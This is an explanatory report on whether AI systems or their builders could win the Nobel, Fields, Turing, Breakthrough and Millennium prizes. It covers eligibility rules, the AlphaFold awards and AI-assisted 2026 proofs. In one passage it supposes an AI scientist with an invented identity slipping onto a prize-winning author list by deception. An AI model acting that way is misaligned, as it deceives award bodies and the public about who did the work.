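In June 2026, the IMU endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which grew out of a conference in Leiden. In it, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) argue that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems". Christoph Sorger, the IMU's secretary general, announced the union's support on the day the declaration came out, in *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Sorger, 2026).

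The declaration contains nothing about medals, and the IMU's endorsement did not change the rules for any of them. But a medal is a form of credit, so a committee that gave one to an AI would go against a principle the IMU had just endorsed.

The IMU's General Assembly, which can change the union's statutes, met in New York on 20 and 21 July. The fifteen resolutions published by the IMU (2026) cover topics such as its tax status, online meetings and the new Ladyzhenskaya Medal, but none mentions AI or changes the Fields Medal.

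AI got far more attention at the congress that followed in Philadelphia. In its July newsletter, the IMU (2026) described AI as one of the event's strongest themes, with discussions of proof, attribution and peer review. Jim Portegies, who convened the declaration's working group, was due to speak about it on an IMU panel on 26 July, according to the IMU's May newsletter (2026). Terence Tao, a 2006 medallist, planned a public lecture on why mathematicians should not lose the "distinctively human features" of their profession, as he explained in the Simons Foundation's *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026).

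Nothing in the published rules excludes AI-assisted proofs from counting towards the 2030 medals. In the declaration, Alper and colleagues don't ask mathematicians to stop using AI, but they want them to disclose the tools they used, take full responsibility for the result and publish it in a peer-reviewed outlet. A 35-year-old who did all this could be a candidate with a theorem that an AI had helped to prove. If a company announced a proof in a blog post and named no human author, the committee would have nobody to consider.

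It is harder to predict how much credit a committee would give for such a theorem, but the views of Ulrike Tillmann, who will probably chair the 2030 Fields committee, offer some clues. The IMU president normally chairs the committee, and in July the General Assembly elected her president for 2027 to 2030. Tillmann, who wrote the IMU's statement of support for the declaration, called mathematics "a profoundly human endeavour" that should always remain one.

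Past medallists often sit on the committee too, and many of them don't consider solving a problem the main achievement. In September 2026, 25 medallists published a letter describing solutions as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). They were not writing on behalf of the IMU. If future committees share their view, a candidate who explains an AI's proof and builds a theory on it will have a much better case than one who only obtained it.

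### The Turing Award

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer scientists, gives the Turing Award every year. ACM reserves it for "an individual" whose technical work has made a lasting contribution to computing, according to its description reproduced in the University of Guelph's *A.M. Turing Award 2023*. Google funds the $1 million prize.

"An individual" suggests one human winner, but ACM has let up to three people share the Turing Award. By 2025, 79 people had won the 59 annual awards, according to the encyclopedia entry *Turing Award*. ACM's *Call for Awards Nominations* offers a different prize, the Lawler Award for humanitarian uses of computing, to "an individual or group". The Turing description has no such wording, so ACM would need to depart further from its text to honour a large team, and further still to honour a machine.

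The work must include a "particular outstanding and trend-setting technical achievement", according to the University of Guelph's *A.M. Turing Award 2024*, another copy of ACM's text. Nominators also need letters from prominent people in the field that give clear evidence of lasting impact. This text sets no age limit and has no rule about dead candidates. ACM expected the winner of the 2008 award to give an address for one of its journals, according to the Communications of the ACM's *ACM A.M. Turing Award Nominations Solicited*, and an AI could write such an address.

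According to ACM, the most suitable nominator is a recognised member of the community from a different organisation. This is advice more than a ban, but it would discourage an AI company from nominating its own system or staff. ACM's guide to establishing awards defines a "prize" as an award that allows self-nomination, which suggests that the Turing Award does not. ACM's *Conflict of Interest Guidelines* bar members of an award committee from winning that award while they serve.

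The Turing Award fits the builder reading better than any other prize. Marvin Minsky won in 1969 and John McCarthy in 1971, both for founding work on AI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 award for their work on deep neural networks, the technology behind today's AI systems. The 2024 award went to Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for reinforcement learning, a way of training machines by reward. If "AI wins a Turing Award" only requires ACM to honour people for AI methods, it has been true since 1969.

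The discovery reading is much harder to satisfy, because the finding itself must contribute to computing. Suppose an AI found a fast way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers, which would break much of the encryption on the internet. ACM could satisfy the discovery reading by honouring the researcher who set the AI to work on the problem and recognised the answer. Honouring the engineers for designing the AI would satisfy only the builder reading. If the AI found a cure for Alzheimer's disease instead, the finding would fall outside the award's subject.

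Since 2023, ACM has also prohibited listing AI tools as authors in its publications, although people may use such tools if they disclose it. The policy does not restrict nominations, but it could affect them indirectly because nominators rely heavily on published papers to show who achieved what. Someone trying to show that an AI deserved the credit would have to use disclosure statements and laboratory records.

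### How the Breakthrough Prize treats teams

The technology investor Yuri Milner and his wife Julia founded the Breakthrough Prize Foundation. Each year it awards $3 million prizes, normally one in fundamental physics, one in mathematics and three in the life sciences. The rules on sharing differ by subject:

- In physics, any number of people can share a prize, under the Breakthrough Prize's *Rules* for that subject.
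- In the life sciences, the committee may honour more than one person, "including to collaborations", and divide the money among them, under the Breakthrough Prize's *Rules* for those prizes.
- In mathematics, the prize goes to "an individual", according to the call for nominations that the Breakthrough Prize (2026) issued in April. The committee can split it for joint work in exceptional circumstances, according to Grantable's *Breakthrough Prizes in Fundamental Physics, Life Sciences and Mathematics Grant*, a summary for applicants.

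The Breakthrough Prize's physics and life-sciences rules set no age limit and include no clause about dead candidates. Anyone can nominate a candidate other than themselves. The online nomination form requires biographical information, at least one letter of recommendation and references to published work. In the life sciences, the cited work may be no more than 15 years old. In 2023 the prize began accepting group nominations for a single breakthrough, so a nominator no longer has to choose one leader from a team (Breakthrough Prize, 2023).

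People could therefore submit an AI's name far more easily than for a Nobel. But the April call invites them to "nominate another person", and the form's request for a biography clearly implies a human candidate. The call does not mention AI as either a candidate or a tool.

Previous winners choose the new ones. The life-sciences committee for 2027 includes Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who won the prize for AlphaFold. They would understand an AI-assisted discovery well, but they might have a conflict of interest if their company's system had made it. Tao, who signed the medallists' letter, sits on the mathematics committee.

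The foundation can also give a special prize in physics at any time, without nominations, so a sudden discovery can win a Breakthrough Prize sooner than any of the other three, as one did in 2016.

### LIGO, CERN and the 2017 Nobel Prize

In September 2015 the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO), a pair of detectors in the United States, picked up gravitational waves for the first time. These tiny ripples in space and time came from two merging black holes. The researchers announced the detection on 11 February 2016, and the foundation gave them a special prize less than three months later, on 2 May.

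The foundation split $1 million of the $3 million among LIGO's three founders, Ronald Drever, Kip Thorne and Rainer Weiss. Another 1,012 contributors shared the remaining $2 million, receiving just under $2,000 each. Of these, 1,005 had co-authored the discovery paper, and the other seven were scientists who had made important contributions.

The Nobel committee had to treat the same discovery differently. In October 2017 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half the physics prize to Weiss and split the other half between Thorne and Barry Barish, who had led LIGO through its construction. Barish had been only one of the 1,012 contributors in the Breakthrough announcement. Drever had died in March 2017, so the rule on dead candidates excluded him.

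In April 2025, the Breakthrough Prize Foundation gave its physics prize to four collaborations at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, for their work with the Large Hadron Collider. The prize covered 13,508 people.

| Collaboration | Researchers | Share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 5,345 | $1 million |
| CMS | 4,550 | $1 million |
| ALICE | 1,869 | $500,000 |
| LHCb | 1,744 | $500,000 |

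An equal split would have given each of them about $220. The collaborations instead donated the money to a CERN foundation that supports doctoral students.

A collaboration award removes one of the hardest problems with a prize for an AI's discovery, which is deciding whom to leave out. In the invented Heron case, the Academy could honour at most three of the engineers, laboratory staff and doctors involved, but the Breakthrough foundation could honour everyone. Outsiders such as forecasters would also learn less from the award about who did what, because a list of a thousand names wouldn't show whether the AI or a few of the humans had made the crucial step.

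### Could a member list include an AI?

The Breakthrough Prize Foundation took most of the LIGO winners' names from a paper's author list, and it also used co-author lists for CERN. Authorship rules therefore largely determine who can win. Most large scientific publishers have refused to accept AI systems as authors since 2023, so a list compiled this way would normally contain only people.

At LIGO, for example, software searching the incoming data flagged the first gravitational-wave signal about three minutes after it arrived, before any human had noticed it. The people who wrote and ran the software could share the prize as authors, while the program was treated as part of their equipment. A modern AI that planned the experiment as well as searching the data would have a stronger claim to credit, but current publishing rules would still exclude it from the author list.

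A machine could get onto a list by deception. In 1975 the American physicist Jack Hetherington listed his cat as co-author of a paper in *Physical Review Letters*, under the name F. D. C. Willard. An AI scientist with an invented identity, of the kind Kitano proposed, would be much harder to spot among 13,508 names than among three Nobel laureates. The foundation could remove the name once someone discovered the deception. An accidental listing would also be poor evidence that a committee had meant to honour a machine.

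An openly listed AI would be a more serious case. If a collaboration added Heron to its member list and the foundation published the list unchanged, Heron's name would appear in an official record of the winners, and someone could argue that this satisfied the named-laureate reading. But the rules on sharing cover "people" in physics and "more than one person" in the life sciences, so the foundation would have good grounds to remove the entry. The foundation also doesn't treat everyone on such a list as a full laureate in every respect. Past winners are invited to help choose future ones, but the LIGO and CERN awards alone covered more than 14,000 names, and the physics committee for 2027 has only 33 members.

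A resolution criterion that includes the Breakthrough Prize should therefore specify whether being listed as a member of a winning collaboration counts as winning. If it does, listing an AI as a member could be enough to resolve a question about the significance of AI's discoveries.

### The four prizes compared

In the table, "not stated" means that the published eligibility text contains no rule on the point.

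| Question | Nobel (sciences) | Fields Medal | Turing Award | Breakthrough Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the winner be a person? | Yes, on the ordinary meaning of "the person who" | Not stated, but the IMU assumes it | Yes, "an individual" | The rules refer to people throughout |
| Must the winner be alive? | Yes, when the prize is announced | Not stated, though promise of future work implies it | Not stated | Not stated in physics or life sciences |
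| How many can share? | Three per prize amount | Nobody shares a medal; usually four medals per congress | Not stated; three at most so far | Any number in physics; several in life sciences; normally one in mathematics |
| Who may nominate? | Qualified people; no personal applications | Nominators write to the committee's chair | Preferably a recognised colleague from another organisation | Anyone, except the candidate |
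| How often? | Every year | Every four years; next in July 2030 | Every year | Every year, plus special physics prizes at any time |
| Is there an age limit? | No | Yes, 40th birthday no earlier than 1 January of the congress year | Not stated | No |
| Can a team win? | The statutes allow institutions, but the science bodies have never chosen one | No provision | No provision | Yes in physics and life sciences |

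## Prizes given to people for work done with AI

The awarding bodies have so far given their prizes to people, some of whom won for building AI. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences honoured such work on two consecutive days in October 2024, first in physics and then in chemistry. The chemistry prize is harder to classify than the physics prize, which is straightforward, because AlphaFold has produced millions of scientific results that no human had worked out, and someone could argue that the Academy was honouring those results too.

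### The 2024 physics prize

On 8 October the Academy gave the physics prize to John Hopfield of Princeton University and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". A neural network consists of simple connected units, and training it means adjusting the strength of the connections.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) describes the work of Hopfield and Hinton. Hopfield invented a network that stores patterns, such as images, and recovers them from distorted copies. He borrowed his mathematics from the physics of magnetic materials, in which every arrangement of the atoms has a certain energy. Training gives the stored images low energy. When the network receives a distorted image, it updates its units step by step to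 lower the energy until it reaches the most similar stored image. Hinton built on this network to create the Boltzmann machine, which learns from examples what is typical of a kind of data and can then classify images or create new ones.

The award fits only the builder reading. The Academy noted that Hinton's method can "autonomously find properties in data", but it rewarded the method, not any property a machine had found. Ellen Moons, who chaired the physics committee, mentioned the use of neural networks to develop new materials as one benefit of the laureates' work, so results obtained with AI helped to justify the prize even though it was not awarded for them.

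### The 2024 chemistry prize

A day later the Academy gave half the chemistry prize to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design". Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half "for protein structure prediction" (Rottinghaus, 2024, *Nobel for 'breakthrough in biochemistry'*).

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen won the 1972 chemistry prize for finding that the order of the amino acids essentially fixes the shape. Working out the shape from the order remained extremely hard. *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024), the committee's scientific background paper, cites an estimate of about 10<sup>47</sup> possible shapes for a chain of 100 amino acids.

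Since 1994, researchers have tested methods for predicting protein structure in CASP, a blind contest held every two years. Experimenters who have just determined a protein's structure keep it secret while other teams try to predict it. The score is roughly the percentage of the protein chain that a team places close enough to its true position. For the hardest proteins, the best average score stayed below 40 until 2016. The first AlphaFold reached about 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached about 90 in 2020, comparable to experimental accuracy.

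AlphaFold 2 starts by lining up a protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. Amino acids that touch tend to mutate together, so the comparison contains clues about which parts of the chain are close together. One part of the network refines these clues along with a table of distances between pairs of amino acids. A second part then positions the chain in space, and the network feeds the result back into itself several times to improve it.

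### Did the Academy reward AlphaFold's findings?

Scientific American described both 2024 awards as prizes for the science behind AI systems, not for science done by them. This is plainly right for the physics prize but needs more of an argument for the chemistry prize, because each structure AlphaFold predicts is a claim about nature that an experiment could confirm or refute. According to the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), experimenters had determined just over 190,000 structures in 60 years. AlphaFold's public database opened in July 2021 with about 360,000 predicted structures and has since grown to 200 million, from more than a million organisms.

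AlphaFold 2's decisive success came at CASP, where it predicted structures that experimenters had already determined but were holding back. This showed that the method worked, but added no new structures to science. The Academy's background paper treats the database of 200 million structures as a consequence of that success. If the Academy had honoured Hassabis and Jumper for those 200 million structures, the award would satisfy the discovery reading.

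The citation doesn't name a finding either, since "protein structure prediction" is something people can now do. Utrecht University's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024 for AlphaFold2 and protein design* (2024) likewise credits Hassabis and Jumper with predicting protein structures with AlphaFold's help. By contrast, the citation in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026) names both an instrument, IceCube, and a discovery made with it. A similar citation naming an AI system and a specific thing it had found would satisfy both the builder and discovery readings.

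According to the background paper, AlphaFold 2 "can be viewed as the first real scientific breakthrough of artificial intelligence". This could mean a breakthrough in making AI or one made by an AI, which would support the discovery reading. The first meaning fits better, because the same sentence describes the system's design as an ingenious piece of engineering by Jumper, Hassabis and their coworkers.

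A stronger argument comes from the paper's explanation of why AlphaFold 2 works. Johan Åqvist, the committee member who wrote it, thinks the program has in effect learned how likely different kinds of atoms are to lie at various distances from each other. If so, it has general knowledge of protein physics that nobody programmed into it. But that knowledge is spread across the network's internal settings, and AlphaFold did not state it as a law or recognise its importance. Stefan Hell's standard for a discovery includes seeing that a result is worthwhile, so AlphaFold's learning would not count as one.

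Baker's half of the prize may be the better case for the discovery reading. In 2003 he and his coworkers published Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids with a fold that no one had seen in nature. Their program, Rosetta, assembled it from short fragments of known proteins, trying many sequences and shapes and ranking them by a formula for their energy. An X-ray study of the real protein confirmed the design. If Rosetta counts as an AI, Baker won partly for a design that an AI had produced. Most people wouldn't call it one, because humans wrote its energy formula and its users decided to look for a new fold. Someone who counts any automated search as AI could still argue that the discovery reading came true in 2024.

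| Reading | Physics: Hopfield and Hinton | Chemistry: Baker | Chemistry: Hassabis and Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named-laureate | No | No | No |
| Builder | Yes | Only if Rosetta counts as AI | Yes |
| Discovery | No | Arguably, if Rosetta counts as AI | Probably not |
| Quality | No | Arguably, if Rosetta counts as AI | Probably not, since the Academy judged the method |

People still talk as if AlphaFold itself had won. *And the winner is…Alphafold!*, by the historians and philosophers of science Hocquet, Wieber and Carrier (2025), congratulated the system as "recipient of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry" while noting that the official winners were human. Press coverage alone would therefore be a poor way to settle a question about the named-laureate reading. The word "discovery" is also a poor test of the discovery reading, because Heiner Linke, who chairs the chemistry committee,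 used it for both halves of the 2024 prize, according to Rottinghaus.

### Two laureates from 34 authors

The paper that described AlphaFold 2 in *Nature* in 2021 has 34 authors. Jumper is listed first and Hassabis last, and the other 32 did not share the prize. They include Andrew Senior, who was first author on the original AlphaFold paper. The Nobel rules allow at most three people to share a prize, and Baker was one of them, so the Academy could choose only two people from DeepMind.

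The paper's contribution statement, which begins "J.J. and D.H. led the research", supports the Academy's choice. A commenter on the prediction market *Will Demis Hassabis win a Nobel prize?* quoted that line but took it to suggest that Hassabis had mainly managed the project. The commenter thought a Nobel committee was unlikely to honour the "institute director" and would want a leading investigator who had contributed to the science. Traders gave Hassabis a 27% chance. The Academy evidently considered his contribution scientific enough, as it credits him by name for both versions of AlphaFold.

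"The people who built the AI" can also mean people outside DeepMind. Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors protein design and modeling* (2024) pointed out that Hassabis and Jumper had used the method that earned its developers the physics prize. That is true if the method is neural networks in general, but AlphaFold 2 is neither a Hopfield network nor a Boltzmann machine. It uses the transformer, a design published in 2017 by eight other researchers, none of whom shared either prize. The Academy also acknowledged that the breakthrough depended on decades of work by the structural biologists whose measurements were used to train the system.

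### From the result to the prizes

The Breakthrough Prize Foundation honoured AlphaFold before the Academy did, announcing a life-sciences prize for Hassabis and Jumper in September 2022, less than two years after the 2020 contest. ChemistryViews' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024 has been awarded to* lists the prize among Hassabis's many awards for the system. The foundation has no three-person limit, yet it chose the same two people the Academy later chose, so the Nobel's limit can't be the whole reason most of the team went without one.

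In September 2023 AlphaFold also won a Lasker Award, an American prize for medical research. According to a Guardian report posted on the prediction market Manifold, 32 Lasker winners had received a Nobel in the previous 20 years. The Nobel for AlphaFold followed in October 2024, just under four years after the contest, while Hopfield and Hinton had waited about four decades for theirs.

Work on AlphaFold won prizes quickly partly because independent judges in the CASP contest had already measured its improvement on a problem that biologists had recognised for half a century. Prize committees usually have to wait for that kind of evidence. DeepMind also published the program's code, which let other scientists test it. An AI-made finding in a field without such a contest could easily take longer to win a prize, even if it were just as important.

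Some forecasters used the earlier prizes as evidence about the Nobel. On the Manifold market *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*, one trader argued that the Breakthrough Prize showed AlphaFold was roughly Nobel-worthy. The trader guessed the committee's opinion correctly, but the argument doesn't settle whether the honoured discovery belonged to the AI or to its makers.

### How the AlphaFold questions resolved

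The Metaculus question about AlphaFold's creators drew 45 forecasters. Its title specified the people, the system, the prize and the deadline, so it could resolve yes without anyone deciding whether AlphaFold was intelligent or had discovered anything.

On Manifold's market of the same name, one trader asked whether a prize for other work would count, such as a literature prize for a book. Another quoted the criterion's phrase "specifically for their contributions to their iteration of AlphaFold", and the first agreed that it was clear.

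Even this wording needed a little interpretation. The official citation for Hassabis and Jumper doesn't name AlphaFold, so a very literal reader could have demanded more evidence. The Academy provided it in its background paper, under a heading that calls AlphaFold 2 "the real breakthrough". If "the creators" had meant all 34 authors, the answer could not have been yes, because at most three people can share the prize.

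The Academy's decision was hard to predict, even though the question was clearly worded. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, Manifold's traders still put the chance of a yes at only 43%, although six more rounds of Nobel Prizes remained before the deadline.

Metaculus asks a vaguer question: when will an AI first win a Nobel prize? It kept the question open after the 2024 awards, even though people had by then won the prize for building an AI, which is one way to read the question.

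### Awards in 2025 and 2026

None of the science Nobels of 2025 and 2026, and none of the 2026 Fields Medals, honoured a finding credited to an AI.

| Award | Winners | Honoured for |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 2025 | Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell, Shimon Sakaguchi | How the immune system spares healthy cells |
| Physics 2025 | John Clarke, Michel Devoret, John Martinis | Quantum tunnelling in electrical circuits |
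| Chemistry 2025 | Susumu Kitagawa, Richard Robson, Omar Yaghi | Metal–organic frameworks, a family of porous materials |
| Medicine 2026 | Karl Deisseroth, Peter Hegemann, Georg Nagel | Light-gated ion channels and optogenetics, which uses light to switch nerve cells on and off |
| Physics 2026 | Francis Halzen | IceCube and high-energy neutrinos from space |
| Chemistry 2026 | Henri Kagan, Kenso Soai | Reactions that favour one of two mirror-image molecules |
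| Fields Medals 2026 | Yu Deng, John Pardon, Jacob Tsimerman, Hong Wang | Work in several areas of mathematics |

Much of this science is too old for an AI to have played a leading part. *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2026* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2026) dates Kagan's decisive step to 1986 and Soai's final result to 2003. Halzen's work towards IceCube began in the 1980s. The lack of an AI-made finding among these awards is therefore weak evidence about what AI systems could discover in 2026.

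The 2026 Fields Medals honoured some much newer work. Pardon, for example, proved the MNOP conjecture, a 20-year-old claim that two ways of counting curves on certain shapes give the same answer. The Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to Four of World's Top Mathematicians* (2026) credits the proof to Pardon, not to an AI system.

Barto and Sutton's Turing Award, announced in March 2025, did not honour a finding credited to an AI, and neither did the Breakthrough physics prize given to the CERN collaborations that April. Forecasters would need to check the Turing Award announced in 2026 and the other Breakthrough Prizes of 2025 and 2026 before concluding that no AI-made finding has won any of the four prizes.

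## The Millennium Prize rules and the AI proofs of 2026

In 2026 two solutions found with AI became candidates for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar Millennium Prize. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one of the seven prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture.

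Unlike a Nobel committee, the Institute doesn't have to judge whether a solution is significant, because it chose the problems for their importance. It still has to decide whether the solution is correct and who should get the money, and its rules are far more detailed about correctness than about credit.

### From a proof to a prize

The current rules are in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, which its board adopted on 26 September 2018. The Institute's website, in *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, describes this document as complete and offers no further guidance. A solution has to pass through five steps:

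1. A "Qualifying Outlet" publishes a complete solution to the problem as the Institute officially describes it.
2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians around the world examine the solution rigorously.
3. The Institute determines that the solution has achieved general acceptance among mathematicians.
4. The Institute decides whether the solution merits detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a special advisory committee of at least three people, including two experts in the area, to examine the solution and report back.
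5. The Institute decides whether to award a prize, and to whom.

The Institute does not accept direct submissions or requests to recognise a solution, because it expects any plausible solution to be "effectively unmissable".

A qualifying outlet is normally a refereed mathematics publication with a worldwide reputation. It must have named editors whom people can contact, at least one editor who knows the field well enough to find a suitable referee, and a published refereeing process that satisfies the Institute. It must also be listed in MathSciNet, a database of mathematical literature. A personal website or company blog would not qualify. But the Institute may relax or drop these requirements if experts it has chosen advise that a published solution is likely to be correct.

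The only winner so far, Grigori Perelman, also took an unusual route. He posted his work on the Poincaré conjecture to a public archive in 2002 and did not publish it in a refereed journal, according to Gazeta.ru's *Британский Перельман* (2018). The Institute announced his award on 18 March 2010, in a press release cited in the encyclopedia entry *Millennium Prize Problems*, but he turned the money down. The award came more than seven years after the work appeared and eight years before the Institute adopted its present rules.

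To judge general acceptance, the Institute may look at publications by independent researchers, discussion at conferences, and other awards for the solution. A Breakthrough Prize for a proof would therefore make a Millennium Prize for the same proof more likely, so the two awards aren't independent judgements.

The Institute will not consider supplementary material that an author submits, which could cause trouble for a proof that consists mainly of computer code. The rule probably refers to letters and files that people send to the Institute's office. But if a journal printed a readable summary and the author kept the code on a website, the Institute might ask whether the summary alone was a complete solution.

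The advisory committee must report within "a reasonable time". As with the Nobel, its deliberations stay secret for 50 years. The Institute doesn't explain its decisions to people whose solutions it has evaluated, so if it rejected an AI-assisted proof, outsiders might never learn whether the use of AI was the reason.

### Who may receive the million dollars

The rules do not mention AI, and they refer to a winner as a "person". Section 8 lets the Institute give a prize to "one person", and a later clause makes "any person" eligible except current members of the Institute's two boards and anyone whom US tax law treats as too closely connected with the Institute.

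This wording almost certainly excludes an AI system. *AI-beviset för Riemannhypotesen håller*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on the Riemann proof, reached the same conclusion about Claude because the rules provide for payment to persons.

An AI company that published a solution under its own name could make a better case that it is a person under the rules. The closing paragraph binds any person who seeks a prize "for itself and its property", wording that lawyers don't usually use for a human being. The section of the tax code that the rules cite also includes some corporations among its "disqualified persons".

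Section 8 also allows the Institute to divide a prize among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs". It sets no limit on the number of solvers, and a solver's heirs can receive the money after the solver's death, unlike the heirs of a scientist who dies before a Nobel announcement. "Solvers" could describe an AI more naturally than "person" does, but an AI has no heirs, and the eligibility clause refers to persons.

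People who did not complete the proof can also share the prize. The Institute promises to give "special attention" to whether a solution "depends crucially" on insights that someone published earlier. It may mention the earlier work in the prize citation, recommend that its author share the award, or both. This rule does not cover the heirs of an earlier author who has died.

If the Institute cannot determine whether a solution is correct, who should get credit for it, or whether an award is appropriate, it may award no prize for that problem. It can reconsider a refusal if new information emerges, but only after another two years. A dispute over credit could therefore leave a correct proof without a prize.

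Only the Institute may interpret or change these rules. It could add a clause on AI at any time, without the votes that an amendment to the Nobel statutes requires.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution

Freiberger (2026) explains in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* that the Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move, and that engineers use them to forecast the weather and design aircraft. The prize problem asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can develop a "blow-up" (a singularity), where the equations stop giving a physically sensible answer. The Institute accepts a proof of either answer.

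OpenAI announced such a proof. Its mathematicians said that about 10,000 autonomous AI agents under their direction had found a singularity, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents ran on a model unavailable to the public. The article reported that the proof had passed a check in Lean, a language in which a computer tests each step of a mathematical argument. It called the proof the most important yet from an AI model, by a significant margin, "if the result holds up to further scrutiny".

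Two days later the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) praised the announcement as a milestone in the history of mathematics. It noted that OpenAI was the paper's named author, although the paper acknowledged that mathematicians and AI models had worked together. The solution followed a strategy closely related to one proposed by Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whose work the paper cites. The society objected that other mathematicians had no access to OpenAI's model, and it left questions of authorship and credit open.

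By then a public dispute about credit had begun. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, who would announce the Riemann proof ten weeks later, had spent a year on a closely related problem. They had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex and built on ideas from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, according to a Europa Press report in Infobae. Buckmaster told OpenAI about their results shortly before the company announced its own, which went further. He then accused OpenAI of lacking transparency and pressuring him.

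OpenAI denied the pressure but acknowledged that Buckmaster and Alpöge's work had come first. It said it had not looked at specific users' data to get its result, but it could not rule out that anonymised data derived from the pair's use of its tools had helped to train its models. If so, nobody outside the company could easily tell how much they had contributed to the solution.

Buckmaster also alleged that OpenAI had suggested, among other things, removing Alpöge's name from an announcement crediting the solution to OpenAI's internal model, according to the cryptocurrency site Coin360. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that he had never asked for Alpöge to lose authorship "of his own work". That reply does not quite address the allegation, which was about an announcement by OpenAI rather than Alpöge's own paper.

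OpenAI said it would not claim the Millennium Prize, but the rules contain no procedure for claiming one. If mathematicians accept the solution, the Institute can consider it regardless of what OpenAI wants, and could honour other people for their part in it.

A mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined the prize going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, since their programme had led to the solution and the Institute could not award the prize to an AI. The clause on earlier work partly allows this. It lets the Institute *include* an earlier author in an award, which suggests that someone else has already qualified as the solver. To give Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the full $1 million, the Institute would have to interpret the clause generously or treat them as the solvers.

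Martin Bridson, the Institute's president, told Europa Press that these were exciting times for mathematics. The Institute said that the problem was apparently solved and that it would carry out its process calmly. It did not take a side on who deserved credit.

### The Riemann proof and the Lean check

In 1859, the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The function equals zero at the negative even integers, and Riemann suggested that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that, if he was right, this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

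According to Anthropic, Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis in an earlier attempt but had found a smaller new result. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that, according to Alpöge's note, serious work on the new proof began on 6 October 2026 and the breakthrough came on 15 November. A day later, he and Claude had extended the proof to the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a broader statement that also covers close relatives of the zeta function. The proof does not cover every wider family to which mathematicians have extended the hypothesis.

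Alpöge posted a four-page note with 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files instead of a conventional paper. Anthropic's shares began trading that week, when the company had an obvious interest in good news, so an independent check mattered a great deal.

Lean uses a small program called the kernel to check that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. A proof can pass this check and still fail to solve the problem. Its author may have stated the theorem wrongly in code, or may have assumed something that needed proof. The kernel could also have a bug.

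Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a log of checks that dealt with all three dangers:

- Two separate comparison tools found that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Mathlib had contained that statement before Alpöge released his proof.
- The five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).
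- Independently written checkers accepted the proof. One of them, nanoda, took about 28 minutes and another, con-leche, took just over three.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof and certifying both it and the way the code states the hypothesis. The organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib endorsed the statement. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they also reported that con-leche and a related checker come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument. The volunteers had tested an exported copy of the proof, which could not run any harmful code hidden in the original files.

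On 22 November Lean's standard kernel was still checking the complete export, according to ixbt.com's *Гипотеза Римана* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* nevertheless judged the Lean result to be as close to a confirmation as anyone could offer for now. That seems right, because for the result to be wrong, either several programs that share little code would all have to fail in the same way, or the people comparing the statements would have to have missed an error in the statement of one of the most familiar conjectures in mathematics.

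The Institute's rules require that a solution be correct and that mathematicians come to accept it. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, explained the difference between correctness and acceptance in an interview in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, a compilation that draws on Associated Press reporting. After reading an ordinary proof, he expects to understand why the result is true. A successful computer check makes him nearly sure that he will agree with the proof, but he still has to work to understand it.

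Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation of the methods, and Alpöge hopes to write a simpler one. The list of evidence for general acceptance does not mention computer checks, but it lets the Institute consider any other sign of consensus, so the Lean statement could count.

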